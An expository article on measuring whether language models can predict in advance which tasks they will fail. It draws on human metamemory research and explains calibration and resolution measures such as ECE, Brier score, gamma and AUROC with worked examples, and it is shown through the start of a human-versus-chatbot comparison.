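# Measuring whether language models know in advance which tasks they will fail

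## Forecasting one's own errors: the question and its origin in memory research

A large language model can estimate its chance of success at a task before attempting it. If this estimate, called a prospective judgment, is accurate, a user can decide beforehand which tasks to leave to the model and which to hand to a person or another model (deferral). Psychologists have studied the same kind of estimate in people since the 1960s, as part of research on metamemory, people's knowledge of their own memory. That research has supplied much of the vocabulary for the work on language models and identified several pitfalls that also apply to it.

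*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who needs a fault in a login service fixed. Before giving the job to a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands), she asks a second copy of the same model how likely the agent is to succeed. This copy can read the code but cannot run or change it. It estimates a 72% chance of success, reasoning that the issue is well defined, the error message points directly to the problem and the fix follows patterns already in the code. The patch that the coding agent then writes fails.

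That failure proves very little, because anyone who gives 72% should expect to be wrong 28 times in a hundred. Testing whether the model can predict its own failures requires many tasks, a forecast for each, and a record of which attempts succeeded. Even a good match between forecasts and results would have several possible explanations. The model might have some access to what it, in particular, can do. It might only know which bugs tend to be hard, as any experienced programmer does. Or it might give low numbers to everything, which would look like insight if most attempts failed.

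### The feeling of knowing

People often fail to recall a name but feel sure that they know it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether that feeling is accurate. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe his procedure in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*. Participants first tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each answer they could not recall, they judged whether they would recognize it on seeing it. They then took a multiple-choice test on those same questions. The options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

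All failed questions count the same on the recall test. A recognition test is more sensitive and separates answers that are still in memory from those that are not. A feeling that predicts which answers are still in memory must draw on something other than the answer itself, because the participant has just failed to recall it.

Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling was a relatively accurate indicator of what memory stores. His samples were small, but dozens of later experiments used his method or a variant of it, on children and older adults, with material ranging from nonsense syllables to the names of entertainers. According to Nelson and colleagues, such experiments typically find accuracy reliably above chance but far from perfect. In their own experiment, 32 undergraduates ranked the questions they had missed by how likely they thought they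 were to recognize the answer. The ranking correlated with actual recognition at 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because a person given four options can guess right one time in four or eliminate wrong answers, and neither depends much on knowing the answer.

Language models also fail to produce answers they have partly stored. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), models received the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer as a hint. The hint raised accuracy on the trivia set TriviaQA from 77.0% to 89.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 16.8% to 46.9% for a much smaller Qwen model. Psychologists in the 1960s gave people the first letter for the same purpose. A first token also rules out most wrong answers, so the gain probably overstates how much the models had stored. Still,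 to forecast its own failures, a model has to anticipate failed retrieval as well as missing knowledge.

### Judgments of learning, monitoring and control

Hart's participants made judgments about items they could not recall, whereas a judgment of learning is about material a person has just studied. *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) describes the typical experiment. Participants memorize pairs of words, and after each pair they estimate how likely they are to recall the second word when shown the first on a later test. Their predictions are moderately accurate, and they act on these predictions by spending more time on the pairs they expect to forget.

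In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) distinguished monitoring from control. Monitoring, which they compared to listening on a telephone handset, gives a person information about the state of their own memory. Control, which they compared to speaking, is doing something about that state, such as studying longer, stopping or changing method. Errors in monitoring lead directly to errors in control. In one experiment they review, students studied each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the coming test, but then recalled only 49%. Their stopping rule was sensible, but they had misjudged how well they knew the items. For a language model, forecasting its errors is monitoring and deferring is control, so a sensible rule for handing over tasks can also fail when the forecasts are wrong.

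Nelson and Narens also sort judgments by when people make them. Confidence in an answer already given is a retrospective judgment. Prospective judgments are about later performance, and include the feeling of knowing, judgments of learning, and ease-of-learning judgments, which people make before they study. These prospective judgments do not correlate highly with one another. This suggests that people have no single ability to predict their own performance, so we should be cautious about assuming that a language model has one.

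Their view of self-reports transfers well to machines. They treat a report as a reading from an imperfect instrument, and study its errors much as a specialist in optics might study the distortions of a telescope. Researchers can therefore test a model's forecasts without settling whether it is aware of anything, since a forecast is behavior that can be right or wrong. This helps because Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Many papers use the word simply to mean that a model revises its own output.

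### Calibration and resolution

Forecasts can be accurate in two largely unrelated ways, calibration and resolution. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration, because her stated probability matches the actual rate, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster gives 80% on every day that turns out wet and 60% on every day that turns out dry. His average forecast is 66%, which makes him overconfident about rain by 36 points. He still has perfect resolution, meaning that his forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones, so anyone who learned the pattern would know when to carry an umbrella.

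Researchers use different names for calibration and resolution. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) also call calibration "absolute" accuracy and resolution "relative" accuracy. Steyvers and Peters (2025) call resolution "sensitivity" in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. Calibration and resolution can move in opposite directions. When Koriat had people study the same list repeatedly, their resolution improved but their calibration got worse because they became underconfident.

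The engineer with the broken login service can take the 72% at face value only if the agent's forecasts are well calibrated. If she has twenty bugs and time to fix five herself, she needs forecasts with good resolution to pick five that the agent would have failed to fix. A user can lower forecasts that are uniformly too high, but this won't help if the agent's failures and successes got the same numbers.

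### Where a forecast could come from

According to the direct-access hypothesis, people can forecast what they will remember because studying leaves a memory trace and they can perceive its strength. Koriat argued that people instead infer how well they will remember from cues that usually accompany good memory, without observing the trace itself. On this account, their forecasts are accurate only to the extent that those cues correlate with test performance.

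He divided the cues into three classes. Intrinsic cues are properties of the item, such as whether the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues are conditions of learning, namely how often, how long and by what method the person studied the item. Mnemonic cues come from the person's experience of handling the item, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, how familiar the question seems, or whether an earlier attempt at recall succeeded.

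The best evidence for inference comes from the mistakes it explains. Koriat cites an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which people practiced related word pairs until they had recalled them twice and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated pairs better. Relatedness, the obvious cue, had influenced their predictions more than the extra practice had. Print size can also act as a cue. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a study by Rhodes and Castel in which people were more confident of remembering words in large print.

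Koriat also cites evidence that one person's judgments of learning predict another person's recall moderately well, presumably because some items are hard for everybody. This finding matters more for language models because it means that intrinsic cues alone can produce a respectable forecast, without any self-knowledge. The reasons given with the 72% estimate (a clear issue, a helpful error message, familiar patterns) were all intrinsic cues, and another engineer could have listed them after a few minutes with the code. They may not be what produced the number, though, since a model's stated reasons are also self-reports.

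Researchers disagree about which cues a model could use. Cash and colleagues think chatbots almost certainly have intrinsic cues, which they can pick up from statistical patterns in their training text. They think chatbots almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, which depend on feelings that machines do not have. They leave open whether chatbots have extrinsic cues, since a model might respond to conditions the user sets, such as an instruction to take its time.

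Whether models lack mnemonic cues depends heavily on what the term means. If a mnemonic cue has to be felt, models may well lack them, though no test of forecasting accuracy could confirm it. But the ease with which an answer comes to mind can also be described without reference to feeling, and models have something close to it. Steyvers and Peters point to the consistency of a model's answers when it gets the same question many times. They compare this to a later theory of Koriat's, in which people's certainty comes from agreement among the candidate answers they generate internally. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, had trained models forecast their accuracy before answering. On unfamiliar subjects, the forecasts followed this consistency more closely than they followed correctness. Without the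 training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy, so an ordinary chatbot may have the signal even though its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

Consistency is an imperfect cue because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. People have a similar problem. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed that when people fail to recall an answer, their feeling of knowing it depends on how much relevant information comes to mind, whether or not that information is correct.

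An experimenter needs a separate measure of difficulty to tell whether a model is using an internal signal or just judging how hard the question is. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), the experimenters asked models how likely a typical college-educated person would be to get each question right, and compared those ratings with the models' decisions about which questions to answer themselves.

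### How asking can change the result

Asking people to forecast their own performance often changes that performance, which a measurement should not do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues review the experiments in *Individual differences in the reactivity effect of judgments of learning*. In one, two groups studied the same word pairs for the same length of time, and the group that also made judgments of learning recalled more of the strongly related pairs. In another, making the judgments improved recall of related pairs but reduced recall of unrelated ones. Judging each item may keep people's attention on the task, but it may also use up mental capacity that the harder pairs require.

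Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008), in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, identified a worse problem, which is that making a forecast can make people look better at forecasting than they are. When people see the first word of a pair some time after studying it and have to predict whether they will recall the second, most of them silently try to recall it. If they succeed, they give a high forecast, and the success also strengthens the memory. In their simulation, a pair with a 52% chance of recall happens to come to mind, so it gets a forecast of 79 and its chance rises to 76%. A better-learned pair, with a 62% chance, happens not to come to mind, so it gets a forecast of 28 and stays at 62%. The forecasts misrank how well the person had learned the two pairs, but the final test results will tend to match them anyway.

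Asking a language model a question does not ordinarily change its stored parameters, so this strengthening does not occur. However, a forecast can still affect the attempt that follows it, because a model generates each word from all the text before it, called the context. A forecast of failure becomes part of that context and may well lead to a refusal or a perfunctory answer. If the model answers first, the forecast is a retrospective judgment.

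Unlike psychologists, experimenters who study language models can avoid this problem by starting the same model twice from the same state, once for the forecast and once for the attempt, and keeping each text out of the other's context. Kaddour and colleagues do this with their read-only copy. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) applies the same separation to exam questions, using one prompt to elicit only confidence scores and another to ask for the answers. This significantly reduced overconfidence on MMLU and GPQA, two widely used question sets.

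In the game used in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, models could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. When they chose to answer, their answers differed nearly 30% of the time from the ones they had given to the same questions in a plain test. Because a model's answers can change with the context, a forecast it makes in one context may be less accurate about its performance in another.

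### What counts as "in advance"

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. If someone asks such a model how likely it is to solve an equation, it may solve the equation in its reasoning and then report its confidence in the solution. That report is a retrospective judgment, even though the model gives it before its official answer.

Research on people never fully escaped this difficulty, as the silent recall attempts show. Koriat even called the feeling of knowing parasitic on the attempt to retrieve the answer. The clearest human examples of forecasts that come before the answer are quick judgments. Quiz show contestants press the buzzer before they have the answer, and Nelson and Narens report that people can judge fairly accurately whether they could recall an answer, and can do so faster than they can recall it. Such a quick judgment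 cannot rest on the finished answer, though it may rest on the beginnings of a search.

For a model, the nearest counterpart to speed is the amount of text it writes before giving its numerical forecast. Yax and colleagues take the forecast directly after the question, with no text in between. The model may still retrieve a short factual answer before forecasting, in the internal computation that precedes its first word. Kaddour and colleagues use much longer tasks and prevent the copy of the model that makes the forecast from running code or tests, or editing files. That copy can still read the code and sketch a repair in its reasoning.

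A model can forecast "in advance" in the strict sense, before it has written any part of a solution, or in a looser sense, before it has submitted one. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to defer mainly because a forecast that requires solving the task saves no work. For someone studying a model's self-knowledge, it affects what the experiment measures. If the model reasons freely before forecasting, good resolution may show only that it can check its own solutions. To rule that out, the experimenter has to limit the reasoning or at least inspect it.

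## How calibration and resolution are calculated

Suppose a model forecasts its chance of success on ten tasks, then attempts them. It succeeds at four, which it had forecast at 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%. It fails at the other six, which it had forecast at 90%, 85%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 60%. These forecasts are much too high, but the tasks it succeeded at tended to get higher forecasts than the ones it failed. Some common measures reflect only how much too high the forecasts are, some reflect only how well they rank the tasks, and the Brier score combines both.

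### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate. The ten forecasts average 82% and the model succeeds 40% of the time, so it is overconfident by 42 percentage points. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures*, applies the same subtraction to people's confidence in answers they have retrieved from memory and calls the result calibration bias.

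An average can hide errors that go in opposite directions. Imagine a model that gives 100% to half its tasks and 0% to the rest, and succeeds at half of each group. Its overconfidence is zero, although its forecasts for both groups are off by 50 points. Machine-learning researchers often report expected calibration error (ECE) instead, which does not let such errors cancel. They sort the forecasts into bins, take the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the tasks:

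ECE = sum over bins of (tasks in bin ÷ all tasks) × |average forecast in bin − success rate in bin|

With bins ten points wide, the four forecasts of 90% or more average 91.25%, and three of those tasks succeed, so the gap is 16.25 points. The four forecasts in the 80s average 81.25%, and only one of those tasks succeeds, so the gap is 56.25 points. The remaining two forecasts, 70% and 60%, are each alone in a bin, and both tasks fail, so the gaps are 70 and 60 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, is 42 points, or 0.42. It equals the overconfidence here because the average forecast is too high in every bin.

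The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If we lower all ten forecasts by 42 points, overconfidence disappears, but the ECE is still 0.12 with ten-point bins and 0.21 if each distinct forecast value gets its own bin. ECE figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both binned their forecasts the same way.

### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0:

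Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The task that was forecast at 95% and succeeded contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, and the one that was forecast at 90% and failed contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The average over the ten tasks is 0.37. Lower is better, so taken at face value these forecasts are worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25.

If a task's true chance of success is p and the forecast is f, the task's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when f equals p, so stating anything other than one's best estimate makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. ECE is not strictly proper, because a forecaster can get a low ECE by giving every task the overall success rate, even when she knows that some tasks are easier than others.

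In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. His method groups together all the tasks that got the same forecast and compares each group's success rate with the forecast and with the overall success rate:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = average over tasks of (forecast − group success rate)²

Resolution = average over tasks of (group success rate − overall success rate)²

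Uncertainty = overall success rate × overall failure rate

Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so a high value is bad despite the name. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model succeeds. In the example, reliability is 0.239, resolution is 0.107 and uncertainty is 0.240. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty again gives 0.37. The forecasts worsen the score almost entirely through poor calibration.

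Murphy's resolution measures how much success rates differ between groups, regardless of direction, which is not quite what psychologists mean by the term. A model that gave 10% to every task it could do and 90% to every task it couldn't would get the maximum resolution score and a very poor reliability score. Gamma and AUROC would both show that its ranking was reversed.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare across models. A model that succeeds at 95% of its tasks scores below 0.05 if it forecasts 95% every time, while a model that succeeds at half of its tasks scores 0.25 if it forecasts 50% every time. A lower Brier score may therefore show only that a model is better at the tasks.

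A further problem is that small samples can inflate resolution. Four of the example's six distinct forecasts occur only once, so their groups have success rates of 0% or 100% whatever the model knows. If all ten forecasts had been different random numbers, resolution would have reached its maximum of 0.24. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty gives 0.13 as the example's score after perfect recalibration, but *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that such estimates from a sample are too optimistic.

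### Gamma and AUROC

Gamma and AUROC depend only on the order of the forecasts, not their size. Both compare every success with every failure, so four successes and six failures give 24 pairs. C is the number of pairs in which the success got the higher forecast, D is the number in which the failure did, and T is the number of ties.

The success with a 95% forecast ranks above all six failures. Each success with a 90% forecast ranks above five failures and ties with one. The success with an 80% forecast ranks above two failures, ranks below two and ties with two. These comparisons give C = 18, D = 2 and T = 4.

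Gamma = (C − D) ÷ (C + D) = 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80

AUROC = (C + T/2) ÷ (C + D + T) = 20 ÷ 24 = 0.83

Forecasts no better than chance score 0 on gamma and 0.5 on AUROC, so the two figures are further apart than they look. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on the curve shows what happens if the user gives the model every task with a forecast at or above some cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, the model gets three of the four tasks it would complete (75%) and one of the six it would fail (17%). Those two percentages make one point, and other cut-offs give the rest. The area under the line through the points equals the pair count exactly.

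Even a forecaster who knows every probability will usually score below 1 on gamma and AUROC. Spellman and colleagues describe a person who has learned 60 words, ten at each of six levels, with chances of recall of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. She forecasts these chances exactly, and she recalls the forecast share of words at each level. But she recalls two of the words she put at 20% and misses two of those she put at 80%, so some pairs are in the wrong order. In total, 760 pairs are in the right order (C) and 60 are in the wrong order (D), which makes gamma 0.85 (they print 0.84) and AUROC 0.89. Both scores are below 1 because of chance in the outcomes, which better self-knowledge would not remove.

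### How the measures respond when forecasts change

Subtracting 42 points from all ten forecasts makes their average match the success rate. The Brier score falls from 0.37 to 0.20, and all of the improvement comes from the reliability term, which drops to 0.063. Gamma and AUROC do not change, because the order of the tasks is the same. A model can therefore get a much better Brier score by lowering its confidence on every task, without getting any better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

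If the model reports its original forecasts only as "90 or above" or "below 90", three of the successes and one of the failures get the higher label. C falls to 15, D falls to 1, and ties double to 8. AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.79, as expected when information is discarded. Gamma rises from 0.80 to 0.88 because it ignores ties, and merging the forecasts has turned half of the wrongly ordered pairs into ties but only a sixth of the rightly ordered ones.

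In the final example, the model forecasts 40% for every task, like the weather forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every morning. Overconfidence and ECE are both zero, AUROC is 0.5, and gamma is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The Brier score is 0.24, which is better than the original forecasts' 0.37, even though the original forecasts put the tasks in a useful order.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE (ten-point bins) | Brier score | Gamma | AUROC |
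|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 42 points | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| All lowered by 42 points | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| "90 or above" or "below 90" | – | – | – | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 40% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | undefined | 0.50 |

### The dispute over gamma

Psychologists have used gamma far more than AUROC, largely because of Nelson's 1984 article, *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*. Nelson examined eight measures and concluded that gamma seemed to be the best. Nelson also found serious shortcomings in the difference score Hart had used to measure the feeling of knowing, which was the recognition rate on questions people felt they knew minus the rate on questions they felt they didn't.

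Higham and Higham (2018) set out Nelson's reasons for recommending gamma in *New improved gamma*. Gamma assumes only that ratings have an order, so a rating of 80 is higher than one of 40 but need not mean twice as much. It can reach its maximum of 1 under most circumstances, and it works with any number of rating levels. Nelson also thought that methods based on signal detection, such as AUROC, needed many more observations than the one or two dozen that a participant typically supplied. According to Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, half of 64 articles on metacognition published between 2000 and 2008 followed his advice.

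That count came from Masson and Rotello (2009), who argued against the practice. They showed that under realistic conditions, the gamma a researcher calculates deviates systematically from the true value, which is what infinitely fine ratings with no ties would produce. Real ratings cluster, and how much they cluster depends partly on temperament. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe an extreme case, a person so humble that he rates every answer as low confidence. His ratings contain no information, but he may be perfectly able to tell his good answers from his bad ones. In milder cases, two people who are equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones can get different gammas because one uses the top of the scale more.

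Higham and Higham demonstrate the effect of ties with one invented participant, who recalls 30 of 50 words. Sorting her forecasts into ten bins gives a gamma of 0.904. Sorting the same forecasts into five bins gives 0.915, and into two bins gives 0.932.

Their repair starts from the fact that, without ties, AUROC is simply the proportion of pairs in the right order. It follows that true gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1. They therefore calculate AUROC first, with ties counted as half, and convert it. This amounts to keeping the ties in the denominator:

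Repaired gamma = (C − D) ÷ (C + D + T)

For the ten tasks, the repaired figure is 0.67, and it falls to 0.58 when the model reports only the two labels. For Higham and Higham's participant, the repaired formula gives 0.88 with ten bins, 0.86 with five and 0.68 with two, so it now falls as detail is lost. It was closer to the truth than the original in 31 of 36 simulated experiments, each with 100,000 virtual participants. It tends to underestimate, while the original tends to overestimate. Most of the five exceptions combined generous ratings with unequal spread in the evidence behind right and wrong answers.

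The repair largely solves the problem for language models, because studies of them rarely have as few observations as studies did in Nelson's day. Repaired gamma and AUROC contain the same information on different scales, and AUROC is easier to explain. Counting a tie as half also matches how people use the forecasts, because a user whose model gives two tasks the same number has to choose between them at random. The original gamma is safe to compare only between studies whose forecasts are about equally fine-grained. When a model answers 90% to nearly everything, the original gamma is calculated from only a few pairs, and at least one team comparing people with chatbots dropped its gamma analyses.

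### Success rates and guessing

Even after the repair, AUROC still tends to rise when the task gets easier. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) attributes this to guessing. People guess more on hard tasks, and even someone who judges her own knowledge perfectly can't tell which of her guesses are right. More guessing therefore lowers AUROC even when self-knowledge stays the same.

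On multiple-choice tests, correct guesses can give two models different AUROCs even when both know exactly which questions they can answer. Suppose two such models each take a test of 100 questions with four options. Each forecasts a 100% chance of success on the questions it knows and 25% on those it has to guess, so both are perfectly calibrated. The weaker model knows 20 answers and guesses another 20 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The stronger model knows 60 and guesses another 10 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.93. If they had to write out their answers without seeing any options, both could have an AUROC of 1.

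The original form of gamma is 1 for both models, but only because it discards every tie between a lucky guess and a failure. If the low forecasts varied slightly at random, say from 20% to 30%, those ties would be broken at random, and gamma would be about 0.50 for the weaker model and 0.86 for the stronger.

People's test results show the same pattern. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2022), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, ran six experiments with multiple-choice mathematics problems and found that people who did better at the mathematics also had better resolution. They judged this correlation to be probably an artifact, because guessing alone produced a similar one in their simulations, and in a final experiment the correlation appeared with multiple-choice questions but not when people had to supply their own answers. A finding that larger language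 models are better at anticipating their errors needs to be checked for the same artifact if it rests on multiple-choice questions.

### Meta-d′

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised meta-d′ to separate self-knowledge from skill at the task. It applies to experiments in which a person repeatedly chooses between two answers, such as "present" or "absent" for a faint light, and rates her confidence in each choice.

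Signal detection theory assumes that every trial gives her some quantity of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial. The evidence follows one bell curve when the light is absent and another, further up the scale, when it is present. She answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and it measures how well she can see the light:

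d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Someone who reports seeing the light in 84% of the trials where it is present and 16% of those where it is absent has a d′ of about 2.

If she also bases her confidence on this evidence, and feels surer the further it lies from the threshold, her d′ and threshold determine how well her confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can therefore measure this separation and calculate the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce it, which is called meta-d′. If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7. On Fleming and Lau's reading, 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost when she rated her confidence.

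Very little of this carries over to a model that forecasts whether it can fix a bug. Calculating d′ requires hit and false-alarm rates from a choice between two categories, but repairing software isn't such a choice, and a patch can be wrong in many ways. There is therefore no d′ to compare with meta-d′. The ideal observer also bases her confidence on the same evidence as her answer, whereas a forecast made before the work starts cannot use anything the model discovers while doing it. Meta-d′ makes most sense for retrospective confidence ratings, given after each answer to a yes-or-no question.

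The measure is imperfect even in the kind of experiment it was designed for. Barrett and colleagues found that it usually reflected the underlying model well but could be unstable in fairly extreme cases. Guggenmos analyzed a public collection of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants and concluded that no current measure, including the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, is independent of performance.

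In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) ran the same tests on 17 measures of metacognition, using six large datasets in which people made two-choice judgments about what they saw. To check that each measure was valid, he altered a few percent of the confidence ratings, lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should.

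He then compared easy and hard versions of each task. On average, gamma was 2.95 standard deviations higher on the easiest version than on the hardest, and AUROC was 2.29 standard deviations higher, both very large effects. Dividing a measure by the value expected from an ideal observer removed most of this dependence on difficulty, while subtracting the expected value overcorrected.

Rahnev also recoded the ratings to make people look more or less confident overall. As average confidence rose, gamma fell by 0.61 standard deviations and AUROC rose by 0.51. In theory, general confidence should not affect AUROC, and it doesn't when every forecast moves by the same amount, as in the ten-task example. But his ratings had only four or six levels, so pushing them toward one end probably created ties.

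Rahnev found no measure that met every criterion and kept the meta-d′ ratio as the default for experiments of this kind. Like most of the 17 measures, the ratio works only for two-choice tasks. For open-ended tasks, the best summary available is probably AUROC reported alongside the success rate, though a difference in AUROC between a model that solves 30% of its tasks and one that solves 80% may be misleading.

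### Pooling easy and hard subjects

Suppose that a model answers 100 spelling questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 chemistry questions and gets 30 right. It forecasts 90% for every spelling question and 30% for every chemistry question. Its forecasts are constant within each subject, so AUROC is 0.5 for each. Across all 200 questions, however, AUROC is 0.81 and gamma is 0.91. These pooled scores reflect only the difference between the two subjects, but they could be mistaken for evidence that the model can judge individual questions well.

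A pooled resolution score also counts pairs of questions from different subjects. Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. Confidence that differs only between subjects helps a user with a mixed queue of spelling and chemistry questions decide which subject to hand over, but it doesn't help them pick out the chemistry questions that the model will miss. Researchers can separate the two abilities by counting only pairs from the same subject and reporting that figure next to the pooled one.

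Even within one subject, the spread of item difficulty limits resolution. Spellman and colleagues simulated people who knew their exact chance of recalling each of 1,000 items. When those chances averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, gamma averaged 0.63. When the standard deviation was only 10 points, gamma averaged 0.24. The simulated people knew their chances equally well in both cases, but in the second, most items had close to a 50% chance of recall, so there was less to predict.

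Spellman and colleagues recommend using items of varied difficulty, with the same variation in every condition being compared, while Rahnev recommends a single level of difficulty wherever possible, to avoid inflated scores. Spellman and colleagues' advice suits language models better, because real tasks vary in difficulty and users need forecasts that track that variation. But AUROC then depends on the set of tasks as well as the model, so a score from a benchmark with a wide mix of problems will probably overstate how well the model can predict its failures on a narrower one.

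### How many tasks are enough

Ten tasks can be enough to detect gross overconfidence. In the example, a 95% confidence interval around the 42 points runs very roughly from 9 to 75, which excludes zero. The same ten tasks tell us almost nothing about resolution. If the forecasts were unrelated to success and contained no ties, the standard error of AUROC would be:

Standard error = √[(successes + failures + 1) ÷ (12 × successes × failures)]

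For four successes and six failures, this is about 0.20. Chance alone would often produce scores anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, so forecasts with no value could also have scored 0.83.

By the same formula, the margin depends mostly on how many tasks have the rarer outcome. If the model fails half the tasks, a margin of plus or minus 0.10 requires about 130 tasks, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 510. If it fails only one task in ten, the numbers rise to about 360 and 1,420. These figures assume resolution near chance, and the margins narrow somewhat when resolution is good. When two models are tested on separate sets of tasks, each needs about twice as many tasks to give the difference between them the same margin. Testing both models on the same tasks usually narrows that margin, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

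Simulations also show that gamma is noisy when there are few items. Spellman and colleagues simulated perfectly insightful people answering items that varied widely in difficulty. The standard deviation of gamma across runs was 0.24 with 15 items, 0.12 with 60, 0.08 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. With 15 items, a person whose true gamma was 0.63 could easily have got 0.3 or 0.9. The estimates were even noisier when the items varied less in difficulty.

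Rahnev tested the reliability of 17 measures by calculating each one separately from a person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials and checking whether the two results ranked people in the same order. The correlation averaged 0.42 across the measures with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. He recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for studies of how people differ. Retesting on another day gave much weaker agreement. Guggenmos likewise found that studies in this field commonly use too few trials for acceptable reliability.

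Experimenters can easily collect thousands of trivia questions, but long software tasks are harder to collect, and several may come from the same project. Twenty bugs in one codebase are not independent tests, because whatever makes one hard may make the others hard too. A common way to account for this when estimating the uncertainty in AUROC is to draw whole projects at random with replacement, recalculate AUROC, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

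An experimenter can restart a model from the same state, have it attempt one task twenty times, and compare the forecast with the success rate. This removes much of the luck that made Spellman and colleagues' perfect forecaster score below 1. It does not increase the number of different tasks, so how the model would do on others remains uncertain.

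## People and chatbots given the same tests

Many studies of chatbots' confidence have no human comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the errors they report are unusual. Cash and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same five tasks: predicting the winners of American football games, predicting Oscar winners, guessing what sketches depicted, and taking two trivia quizzes with answers that were hard or impossible to look up. The researchers held every chatbot conversation by hand through the public chat interface, using each company's best free version.

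| Task | Date | People | Chatbots (number of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football winners | Nov 2023–Jan 2024 | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5 (9), Bard (10) |
| Oscar winners | March 2024 | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra (15 each) |
| Guessing drawings | May–June 2024 | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash (30 each) |
| General trivia | Jan–Feb 2025 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 (100 each) |
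| University trivia | March 2025 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 (100 each) |

The newest of these results date from March 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released several generations of newer models. Cash and colleagues suggest that technical progress had not improved the chatbots' self-assessment over the period they covered. But the task changed every time the models did, so they could have missed a real improvement.

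Participants made prospective judgments only in the last three studies, where they forecast their total score before the main round. In the football and Oscars studies, they estimated their total score after making all their picks. These estimates were retrospective because the participants had already answered, even though the events had not yet happened. In all five studies, they also rated their confidence in each answer after giving it.

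### The drawing game

Five amateur artists each drew the same 25 words, with 20 seconds for each drawing. Each participant saw one artist's sketches. The first five were practice, and participants were told the correct answers to them. They then forecast how many of the other 20 they would get right. Next they guessed all 20 without feedback, rating their confidence in each guess from 0% to 100%. Finally, they estimated how many they had got right. People had 15 seconds per sketch. They earned a cent for each correct guess and ten cents for an accurate estimate of their total.

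On average, people forecast 13.1 correct guesses, made 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT forecast 13.2, made 12.5, and afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini forecast 10.0, made 0.9, and afterwards estimated 14.4.

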